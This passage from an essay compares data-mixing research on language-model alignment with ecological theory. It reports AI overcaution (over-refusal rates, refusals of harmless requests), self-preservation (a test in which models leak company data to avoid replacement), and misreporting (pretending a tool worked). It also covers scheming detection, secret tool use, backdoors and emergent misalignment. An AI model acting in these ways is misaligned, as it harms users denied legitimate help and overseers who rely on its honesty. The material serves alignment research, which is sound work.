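| 90 | 5 | 95 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 75 | 35 | 110 | 35 | 33.75 | 1.25 |

In the first row, each species yields 0.6 of what it would alone, instead of 0.5. Both values of $\Delta R$ are 0.1, so the complementarity effect is $2\times0.1\times75=15$, and there is no covariance. In the second row, A yields 0.9 of what it would alone and B only 0.1. The values of $\Delta R$ are 0.4 and −0.4, which average zero. Their covariance with each species' yield when grown alone is 10, and doubling this gives 20.

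Both of these mixtures yielded more than the expected 75, but a farmer who sowed only A would have harvested 100. Only the mixture in the third row yielded more than its best member would have alone, which ecologists call transgressive overyielding. A mixture can owe its entire gain to complementarity, as the first one does, and still yield less than its best member.

When Loreau and Hector applied the method to a grassland experiment at eight European sites, complementarity was positive overall. The selection effect averaged about zero, because productive species dominated at some sites and unproductive ones at others. The selection effect Huston had proposed therefore did not explain the benefit of diversity in that experiment.

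The full calculation doesn't work for a language model. An ecologist can weigh the grass and clover from a plot separately, but a model trained on stories and tool use has a single refusal rate, which nobody can divide between the two sources. A developer can still apply the stricter test by training a separate model on each source with the full budget and another on the mixture. With ten sources this takes eleven training runs, which is probably why few researchers have done it.

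### Six kinds of failure, together or separately

Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on the guard models they built for MOOD, their benchmark of alignment failures missing from the guards' training data. They suspected that training a guard on more kinds of failure might improve its performance on an unseen kind only because one of the added kinds resembled it. For instance, the two kinds of deception about tools have a lot in common.

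So they first trained six guards, each on the basic training set plus one of the other six kinds of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it, which they call the union. Then they trained one guard on the basic set plus all six kinds. Both approaches benefit if two kinds of failure happen to be similar, but only the second lets a guard learn something from the combination that it couldn't have learned from any single kind.

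The table gives the share of unseen failures caught by guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Unseen failure | Basic guard | Best guard with one added kind | Union of the six guards | One guard with all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 59.9% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Pretending a tool worked | 0.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
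| Scheming | 37.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Steering users | 82.7% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on all six together helped a great deal with scheming and secret tool use. On the other five kinds, the joint guard was at most 2.3 percentage points ahead of the union, and it was behind on three of them. Its average over all seven kinds was 51.8%, compared with 47.0% for the union, and the lead came entirely from scheming and secret tool use.

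In the row for pretending that a tool worked, the gain is almost purely a selection effect, because nearly all of it came from one source. The guard that had also seen secret tool use caught 28.4% of these failures, while none of the other five additions got a guard above 2.4%. Using all six kinds together raised the figure only to 30.7%.

For scheming, the most useful single addition was jailbreaks, which brought recall to 57.5%, but the six kinds together brought it to 81.6%. The joint guard beat the union on scheming by between 5 and 34 points with all six base models that Feng and colleagues tried. Scheming was the only failure on which it beat the union with every model.

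The comparison with the union is somewhat unfair to joint training. Each guard's threshold let it flag 1% of safe conversations, so the six guards together could flag up to 6%. Allowing more false alarms also raises recall. When Feng and colleagues let the basic guard flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall over the seven failures and the familiar unsafe conversations rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. The union's lead on jailbreaks may therefore have little to do with what its guards learned.

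The stricter test avoids this problem because it compares guards at the same rate of false alarms. On Gemma 2 9B, the joint guard passed it in all seven rows, though by less than 2.5 points in five. Across all six base models, the joint guard beat the best guard with one added kind in 27 of 42 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in one. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lost in five of seven. On Qwen2.5 32B, a guard also trained on secret tool use caught 27.6% of the cases in which an assistant pretended that a tool had worked, but adding the other five kinds cut this to 7.3%.

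Joint training also used more examples. The jailbreak set has 583 conversations, whereas the six sets used to train the joint guard before its test on scheming have 9,229 in total. Some of the improvement on scheming could therefore come from the number of examples rather than their variety. Keeping the total number of examples fixed, as the Cedar Creek experiment did with the weight of seed, would have settled this. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on data diversity alone to handle unforeseen failures, and the results for the other five base models seem to support that advice.

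### Twelve domains or health alone

Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the data they varied at 5% of the reinforcement-learning mixture, which makes their models easier to compare. When that 5% covered 12 domains, scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across 53 evaluations. When it covered only health, scores rose by 11.3 points across 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of those 19 showed a statistically significant gain.

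The two averages come from different sets of evaluations, so they don't show that the narrow data worked better. The set of 53 includes 16 that use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, and on those the twelve-domain model gained only 3.6 points on average. An average over 19 other tests could be higher for reasons unrelated to the training data.

An evaluation of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, allows a rough comparison of health-only and twelve-domain training. Health-only training raised the score from 0.136 to 0.400, and twelve-domain training raised it from 0.145 to 0.364. The twelve-domain scores count only the tasks that neither model refused, but both models refused less than 4% of tasks. The eleven additional domains brought no visible benefit on this test.

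Health may be an unusually strong source. Conversations about symptoms and medicines often call for honesty about uncertainty and caution about irreversible harm, while those about art criticism do so less often. The researchers did not train a model on any other single domain, so we can't tell whether art criticism would have worked as well.

A model trained with all health and science conversations removed from the added data still improved on evaluations of medical and mental-health advice. Data from other domains was therefore enough to improve behaviour on health, as health data had been for behaviour elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the model learns much the same thing from several domains. Such redundant sources add little to a mixture's average performance, although they can still be useful if one of them turns out to be bad.

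The control with a generic helpfulness reward showed that varied conversations were not enough, but it did not show whether variety helps when the reward is right. Testing that would require running the health-only and twelve-domain models on the same full set of evaluations, but no further training.

Health-only data covered one topic, but it may still have rewarded varied behaviour. The researchers did not train a model on any one of the 15 traits alone, so perhaps variety in the traits was what mattered.

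Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that much of aligned behaviour depends on a small number of underlying tendencies. If so, training on a few traits might be enough. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, a single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% in randomly shuffled data. There seems to be a common tendency, but over 70% of the variation lies outside it. The analysis also compares finished models, so it doesn't show what training on one trait would do.

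### Documents and demonstrations

The best evidence that sources complement each other comes from a mixture of only two. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on single exchanges in which an assistant followed the spec. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data.

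| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither source alone worked nearly as well as the combination. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5-32B, but less so for Qwen3-32B, where the demonstrations with reasoning removed most of the problem on their own. The combination still beat the better single source on both models.

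The extra data might explain part of this, since the documents were added to the demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Using both did better than using demonstrations alone at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, and Qwen3-32B needed 10 to 60 times fewer, depending on whether the demonstrations included reasoning. However, this comparison counts only demonstrations and leaves out the data in the documents. With the largest sets of reasoned demonstrations, Qwen3-32B almost stopped misbehaving even without documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. A developer who has many good demonstrations may not need the documents, at least for behaviour this easy to fix.

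A smaller experiment suggests why the two sources work well together. The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining an assistant's taste in cheese, such as its preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed this taste to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations generalized less well.

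This fits the first premise of the coverage argument. The cheese conversations were consistent with several rules, and the documents determined which one the model learned. Clover complements grass in a similar way, by adding nitrogen to the soil for the grass to use. A second set of cheese conversations would also have counted as a second source, but it would probably have added much less.

Li and colleagues also compared adding depth to a spec with adding breadth. They started with five rules and wrote two expanded versions of the same length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other added more detailed sub-rules covering more cases. They kept the amount of training data equal. Both versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the five rules alone.

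Widening the rules' coverage with sub-rules made the models less likely to misuse their safety rules to justify harm, but using the same amount of text to explain the rules helped more. On Qwen2.5-32B, this misuse occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

### Rules that appear in only one source

If documents and demonstrations complement each other, documents should help with rules that the demonstrations leave out. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter meant to share the work fairly. All seven of the charter's clauses appeared in the documents, but the demonstrations depended on only five.

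Models followed those five clauses fully whether or not they had trained on the documents. On the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% with GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% with the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Part of this gain came from examples in the documents, since it shrank on both models when the documents only described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

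In a second test, the researchers invented a new version of Python. Fine-tuning on programs that used some of its rules made models less likely to follow the rest.

This is much weaker complementarity than Li and colleagues found. One reason may be that a model can't work out one of the charter's rules from the others, such as the rule that a voyage goes to whichever qualified crew has had the fewest voyages that year. The spec in the email experiment, by contrast, gave reasons for its guidance that a model could apply to a new case. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in their experiment.

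Baines and colleagues also showed that a source's share of the training data can be a poor guide to its influence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the cheapest crew and the required crew later differed, the model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant picked the cheapest crew against the charter.

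The 164 examples, 2% of the demonstrations, were the only ones that showed which motive to prefer, because the other 98% were consistent with both. By the squared-shares measure, the set's effective number of sources was 1.04, so a developer who looked at that number would have called the set uniform and ignored the 2%. This most resembles what ecologists call the selection effect, except that the most influential source was the rarest one and was special only in being unambiguous.

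Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* adapts the two-stage method to Gemini 3 Flash. It describes the second stage, fine-tuning on chats that show the desired traits, as effective at instilling them robustly, including outside the training distribution. Together with the results from the invented trading world, this suggests that good demonstrations produce much of the effect and that documents help mainly where the demonstrations are ambiguous or incomplete.

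### Broad effects from narrow data

The health-only model is one of many cases in which narrow training data changed behaviour broadly. Most of the others involve bad behaviour. OpenAI fine-tuned models to give wrong answers in one narrow subject each, and for many different subjects this caused misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that represent a "misaligned persona". Strengthening one of these patterns, which represents a toxic character, made a model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. A small amount of harmless training data could reverse the damage, even if the data was unrelated to alignment. In these experiments, a single narrow source was enough to shift behaviour in either direction.

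Narrow training data can change a model's behaviour broadly even when the data is harmless. After researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, it behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, as Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* recounts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-14B that had learned only to name a city for each number, such as Danzig for 91. The model volunteered German nationalist views, although its training data contained no nationalist text.

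These datasets would score as extremely narrow on any of the measures of diversity above. The breadth of their effects probably comes from pretraining, where old bird names appeared alongside other 19th-century writing. Fine-tuning then only has to bring out a pattern the model has already learned. If good behaviour works the same way, a developer may not need a wide range of examples to produce broad effects, though a narrow set gives less control over which pattern comes out.

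Some of these broad effects may occur because models lose earlier training, not because they learn something new. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers posted on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that correct answers are harmless, but OpenAI's answers came from its own models. Answers written by people on a website may differ more from a chatbot's usual replies, so learning them could overwrite some of the model's safety training.

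The same researchers trained a model on risky financial advice and tried to avoid the side effects by changing how fast it learned at different points in training. None of the schedules let the model learn the advice equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere.

Broad effects are not uniform across prompts, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on narrow harmful datasets, in 12 model-dataset combinations, then gave them 822 ordinary prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of that prompt and its average representation of the training prompts. Prompts further from the training average tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, it was only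 −0.07.

The link is probably weaker for any single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the internal layer that gave the best result. A language model assigned the scores, which had a correlation of only 0.60 with a person's. But the link appeared in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

Format mattered as much here as in Claude 4's safety training. When the researchers rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment on the standard test questions fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the internal directions associated with misaligned answers after training on different data. In one model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), while bad medical advice and insecure code produced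 unrelated ones (−0.04). In another model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and by the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of 0.46.

If a dataset's influence fades with distance, there is good reason to add a second dataset far from the first. By this measure, medical and financial advice are little more than one source, and changing the format can add more variety than changing the subject. Li, Dai and colleagues studied only harmful data, so it is uncertain whether good behaviour fades in the same way. The health-only model improved on coding tasks, which suggests that good behaviour can spread to distant tasks, though that model learned by reinforcement rather than from fixed examples.

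Huston's argument about random draws also applies to harmful sources. If 2% of candidate sources contain a hidden pattern like the one in the list of cities, a developer who picks one source at random has a 2% chance of including such a pattern, and a developer who picks twenty has a 33% chance. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* warns that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this kind of generalization. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for an automated auditor, which reads a dataset 50 rows at a time and rates how unlikely the dataset is to cause a given bad behaviour. The instructions describe generalization to unrelated prompts as the most important signal to look for and the hardest.

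## Conflict and dilution among data sources

Adding a data source can make a model worse even if the developer has screened out every source with a harmful hidden pattern. The new data might cause interference, which means that training on it changes the model's weights in a way that undoes what the model learned from another source. It might also cause dilution, which means that it takes up so much of a fixed training budget that the model sees too few examples from other sources. A larger budget can fix dilution by making room for more of those examples, but it can't fix interference.

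### Sources that pull apart

Two sources conflict when the product of their gradients is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) expresses this as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which leaves out their lengths:

$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}<0.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are $(1,-2)$ on helpfulness data and $(1,1)$ on safety data. Their dot product is $1-2=-1$ and their cosine similarity is −0.32. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 on the helpfulness data alone lowers the helpfulness error by about 0.5 and raises the safety error by about 0.1.

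In a mixture with equal shares, the weighted average of the two gradients is $(1,-0.5)$, and the helpfulness error falls by about 0.2 and the safety error by about 0.05. With 90% helpfulness data, the average is $(1,-1.7)$, and the safety error rises by 0.07. The safety error stays the same when safety data makes up one third of the mixture. So training can reduce both errors even when the two sources conflict, as long as neither source's share is too small.

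The 2020 paper also proposed fixing this by removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In this example, the helpfulness gradient becomes $(1.5,-1.5)$. A step along it leaves the safety error unchanged, to this approximation, and lowers the helpfulness error by 0.45 instead of 0.5.

In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients from safety data and from a customer's fine-tuning data. It was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, which indicates no conflict, but fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the customer's examples were harmful and to −0.16 when all of them were. In the main experiment, the customer's set had 1,000 examples and the developer had 100 safety examples. With a quarter of the customer's data harmful, mixing in the safety examples left 37.5% of replies to harmful prompts unsafe.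 Removing the conflicting part of the gradient left 4.2% unsafe, with almost no loss of performance on the customer's task. But Yi and colleagues also changed how the model learned from the safety examples, so removing the conflict may not explain all of the improvement.

Even wholly harmful data gave a cosine of only −0.16. But small cosines are hard to interpret in models with billions of weights, where almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 where a real relationship existed. A single figure for the whole model can also miss local conflicts, so *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the angle separately for each attention head, a small component of the network.

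Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined this kind of conflict inside models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small scoring models on human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the single-goal models into the mixed model, the mixed model shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from the helpfulness model or the harmlessness model.

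The mixed models got right only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one single-goal model had got right. These figures exaggerate the loss because they compare one mixed model with the combined successes of two single-goal models. On the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.3% and the helpfulness-only models 51.3%, so the harmlessness data barely lowered their scores. The mixed models mainly lacked a skill that the harmlessness-only models had learned from their data. On one test of answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction, harmlessness-only models scored 74% and mixed models 21%.

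### Sources that get too little

Adding data sources can dilute training even when the sources don't conflict. If a developer splits a fixed total of 10,000 examples equally among $k$ sources, each gets $10{,}000/k$. Suppose each source teaches one lesson, which takes 1,500 examples to learn. With six sources, each gets about 1,667 examples, which is enough, but adding a seventh reduces this to about 1,429. If the requirement is really that sharp, the model goes from learning six lessons to learning none.

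A source can also lose influence without losing any examples if another source grows. In developing *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, researchers added refusal examples but kept the amount of general data the same. The general data's share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem. The test at that stage had only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

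Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. They found a threshold in the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve only above 30%. At a 20% share, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

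They explain this by limited capacity. A model minimises its total error by storing whatever reduces error most per unit of capacity. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, storing them reduces error less than storing further detail about web text. As a remedy, they tested teaching fewer facts more often. For a larger model, discarding half of the biographies raised recall from near zero to 37%.

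These were hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, whereas "refuse when the request is harmful" is one rule that a model has largely learned in pretraining. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, 164 examples, or 2% of the demonstrations, were enough to change which motive a model followed. The threshold therefore applies better to teaching a model a long list of specific rules than to teaching it a general disposition.

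### Image models whose strengths did not add up

Combining data sources can dilute robustness, as Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained image-recognition models on captioned pictures from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia and Reddit, and compared accuracy on ordinary photographs with accuracy on shifted tests, such as sketches or objects at odd angles. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock pictures helped most with sketches, while Reddit pictures helped most with objects at odd angles.

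Training on a mixture of two sources, with 7.5 million images from each, produced robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone, rather than combining the strengths of both. The same happened when the mixture included all 30 million images, so having fewer images from each source was not the reason.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simplified model with linear classifiers. Let $b_i$ measure how well the classifier learned from source $i$ fits the ordinary test, and $a_i$ how well it fits the shifted one. Robustness is then proportional to $a_i/b_i$. Training on a mixture averages the classifiers, which gives

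$$\frac{w_1a_1+w_2a_2}{w_1b_1+w_2b_2}.$$

With positive values, the combined ratio $(a_1+a_2)/(b_1+b_2)$ always lies between $a_1/b_1$ and $a_2/b_2$. If the sources have ratios of 4/10 and 8/10, an equal mixture has 12/20, or 0.6. The mixture averages the sources without providing the insurance effect, because nothing lets the better source take over when conditions suit it.

The researchers advise against sampling from every available source for the sake of diversity. This is good advice if a developer knows which shift to expect, but a developer who doesn't may still do better with a mixture that is never best than with a single source that turns out to be the worst for the shift that occurs. The theorem is also about linear classifiers, and language models don't always behave as it predicts. Li, Wichers and colleagues got better results from combining documents and demonstrations than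 from using either alone, which the theorem would rule out.

### Why answers from several models did worse

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of varying who wrote the safety data. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. All the training sets used the same 10,000 prompts and differed only in where the answers came from. The researchers trained six models of 7 or 8 billion weights on each set and tested them on 100 harmful prompts. The table averages the results over the six models.

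| Preferred and rejected answers | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o as judge | Attacks that succeeded, keyword check |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself | 14% | 54% |
| Both from a pool of eleven models | 22% | 36% |
| Original pairs, labelled by people | 26% | 74% |
| Both from a pool of six models | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's preferred, the model's own rejected | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's preferred, the model's own rejected | 55% | 85% |
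| A human-chosen answer preferred, the model's own rejected | 57% | 86% |

The choice made almost no difference on general-ability tests. On safety, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns best from its own answers, and their main measure supports this. But the paper's title overstates the case against variety. The pool of eleven did better than the pool of six, and it did best of all on the keyword check, which looks for refusal phrases.

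In all three bad recipes, the preferred answer also comes from one kind of source and the rejected answer from another, so a model can tell them apart by style without learning anything about harm. A simple linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no overlap, and training error on those pairs dropped to near zero within a few steps. The coverage argument requires style to vary independently of the right answer, but in these recipes the two varied together.

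The researchers could not find the cue. Matching the answers' lengths lowered the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%, while cleaning up formatting and matching relevance raised it slightly. They also found that models learned little from pairs of answers that were too hard to tell apart. A developer who wants answers from many models should probably have every model supply both preferred and rejected answers.

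### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Helpfulness data and refusal data are the sources most likely to conflict, and testing only for harmful replies will not detect refusals of harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its rate of unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 2% to 74%. The training data covered only politics and both tests lay outside that topic, so the model had largely acquired a general readiness to refuse.

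Most experiments that vary the ratio of safety data to general data find a trade-off between safety and usefulness. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) held safety data at 4,000 examples and raised general data from 4,000 to 20,000, which cut the safety share from 50% to 17%. This reduced both the loss of general ability and the gain in safety. *DataRx* (2026) varied the safety share on three models during fine-tuning on mathematics and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, a larger share sometimes made attacks more successful, perhaps because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk.

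The content of harmless examples can matter more than their number. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one manipulative and one legitimate. They added about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to 32,405 refusals, so that they made up 13% of the resulting set. On new pairs, needless refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Changing the ratio of harmless examples to refusals mostly trades needless refusals for missed ones, but these examples removed far more needless refusals than they added missed ones. The evidence comes from one topic, one main model and one random seed.

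### When the environment reverses the effect

Each source discussed so far has had an effect in one direction. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) show in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the direction can change with the training environment. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users would be pleased by bad advice, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more each model indulged these users than the others.

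Larger models were less harmful in an environment where the model played a therapist (rank correlation between size and harm −0.84), but more harmful in two others, where it gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). The therapy and advice environments were otherwise similar, so the researchers changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The link became clearly negative only when they also made the vulnerable users unrecognisable from their writing style. Larger models seem to respond better both to explicit warnings and to subtle signs that flattery will be rewarded.

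The protection in the therapy environment came from earlier safety training, not from size alone. Two 7-billion-weight models without that training indulged vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The same safety data protected a large model in one environment but not in another. Eshuijs and colleagues trained in one environment at a time, so they did not test mixtures. But a developer who measured how safety data and reinforcement learning interact only in the therapy environment would have wrongly predicted the direction of the effect in the other two.

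### Room, context and tuning

The first of three common replies to worries about conflict and dilution is that larger models have more room. This is well supported for languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, analysed 774 training runs and estimated that a model can cover four times as many languages, with no loss on any, if it has 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language improves performance on others. Gu and colleagues found that when they doubled a model's size, it could learn facts that appeared about 2.2 times less often in its training data. Both results concern knowledge and fluency, and the reversal that Eshuijs and colleagues found is a reason not to count on size for aligned behaviour.

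A developer can also reduce conflicts by making clear when each behaviour applies. The best evidence for this comes from the paired political prompts, which show the model by example. Giving reasons for a behaviour may also work. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on explanations of why a request is a problem led to fewer false refusals than training on refusal statements, at every size of safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples. The risk is that a model learns the wrong condition and shows a behaviour only in the wrong context.

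Developers can also tune the mixture weights. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations of safety data and data that discourages needless refusal, and found the best balance at 1,200 examples of each. Such tuning works for the tests a developer tunes on, but it offers less assurance about unfamiliar situations. Gu and colleagues also warn that a recipe that suits a small model may not suit a large one, so trial runs on small models can mislead.

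### What is left of interaction strength

May's criterion does not govern training on a fixed mixture, but his formula reappears in a weaker role. Take $k$ sources with equal shares and gradients of length 1, and let the cosines between them have random signs and typical size $a$. In one small step, a source's own data lowers its error by an amount proportional to 1, while the other sources together change it by an amount of typical size

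$$a\sqrt{k-1}.$$

When this reaches 1, about one source in six gets worse in a given step. That would take 40 sources if $a$ were 0.16, the strongest conflict that Yi and colleagues measured, and about 2,500 if $a$ were 0.02, the size of the cosine for harmless data. Beyond that point, more individual sources get worse, but the average still improves.

Interaction strength changes during training, however. If two sources are best fit by different model weights, training settles on average only where the sources' weighted gradients cancel, which means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the gradients early in training can therefore understate a conflict that appears later.

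Measured interactions do not look random either. Longpre and colleagues compared how much text a model needed to learn a language alone and in an equal mixture with another. Their score is zero if the mixture needs exactly twice the text, as dilution alone would cause, and negative if the languages also interfere with each other. Pairs averaged −0.23 when they shared a script and −0.39 when they did not. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (correlation −0.11). The effect of one small training step is the same in both directions, but the effect of a whole run evidently is not, so one source can benefit from another that it harms.

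## Good behaviour that depends on context after mixed training

One way to stop the parts of a system from harming one another is to keep them apart. May suggested this in his 1972 paper, using a community of 12 species as an example. If 15% of the possible links are present and scattered at random, the community is almost never stable. If the same species form three separate blocks of four, with 45% of the possible links inside each block and none between blocks, the community has about the same number of links but is stable 35% of the time.

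The blocks do not affect one another, so the whole community returns to equilibrium only if each block does. All three blocks are stable together 35% of the time, so a single block is stable about 70% of the time ($0.705^3=0.35$).

May's criterion does not predict this advantage. It depends on $nC$, which is $12\times0.15=1.8$ for the random community and $4\times0.45=1.8$ for each block. At the interaction strength and damping in the example, both lie on the unstable side of the limit. The blocks help because they have only four species each. The limit is sharp only for large communities, and a group of four is often stable even on the unstable side. *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (Grilli, Rogers and Allesina, 2016) found that, in communities of 1,000 species, dividing the community into two equal blocks made no difference when interactions averaged zero, as May assumed.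 The division helped moderately when interactions were harmful on average, and in many other cases it did nothing or made the community less stable.

Blocks may matter more for a different kind of stability. Species in real food webs interact mostly within groups, which ecologists call compartments. *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence* (Stouffer and Bascompte, 2011) showed that compartments slow the spread of extinctions, so more species survive in the long run, and that this benefit is greater in more complex webs. An experiment on linked populations of tiny arthropods also found that a modular layout limited the damage when researchers disturbed one population. In a model of the same system, however, modular networks held fewer animals when undisturbed. Ecologists haven't settled how much compartments help. *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability* (Mougi, 2018)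 modelled compartments in different places, with species migrating between them, and found that they helped less than earlier work had suggested and strongly destabilised large webs.

### How a model learns to tell its datasets apart

A language model has no compartments in this sense, because every data source changes the same weights, but it can learn to behave differently on prompts that resemble different sources. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens by accident. For the later stages of training, developers combine many datasets built by different people for different purposes, such as writing code or correcting users' mistakes. Each dataset also has features that nobody chose, such as a typical phrasing or layout. A model whose behaviour depends on these features can fit the training data as well as one whose behaviour depends on what the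 user needs.

When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They then tried dozens of wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku wrongly said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". They saw no clear pattern in the wordings that caused the error. Haiku's first reply included the right sum, so some feature of the question seems to have triggered a habit of contradicting the user, though nobody outside Anthropic can check this against the training data.

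To find more such failures, the researchers built an automated search called SURF. It writes prompts by combining simple features, such as "the query is in Russian", and a judge model scores each reply for one kind of misplaced behaviour. In the next round, SURF favours features from the prompts whose replies scored highest. For each model and behaviour, the table gives the share of the search's final 75 prompts that produced a real failure.

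| Misplaced behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis that ignores distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
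| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

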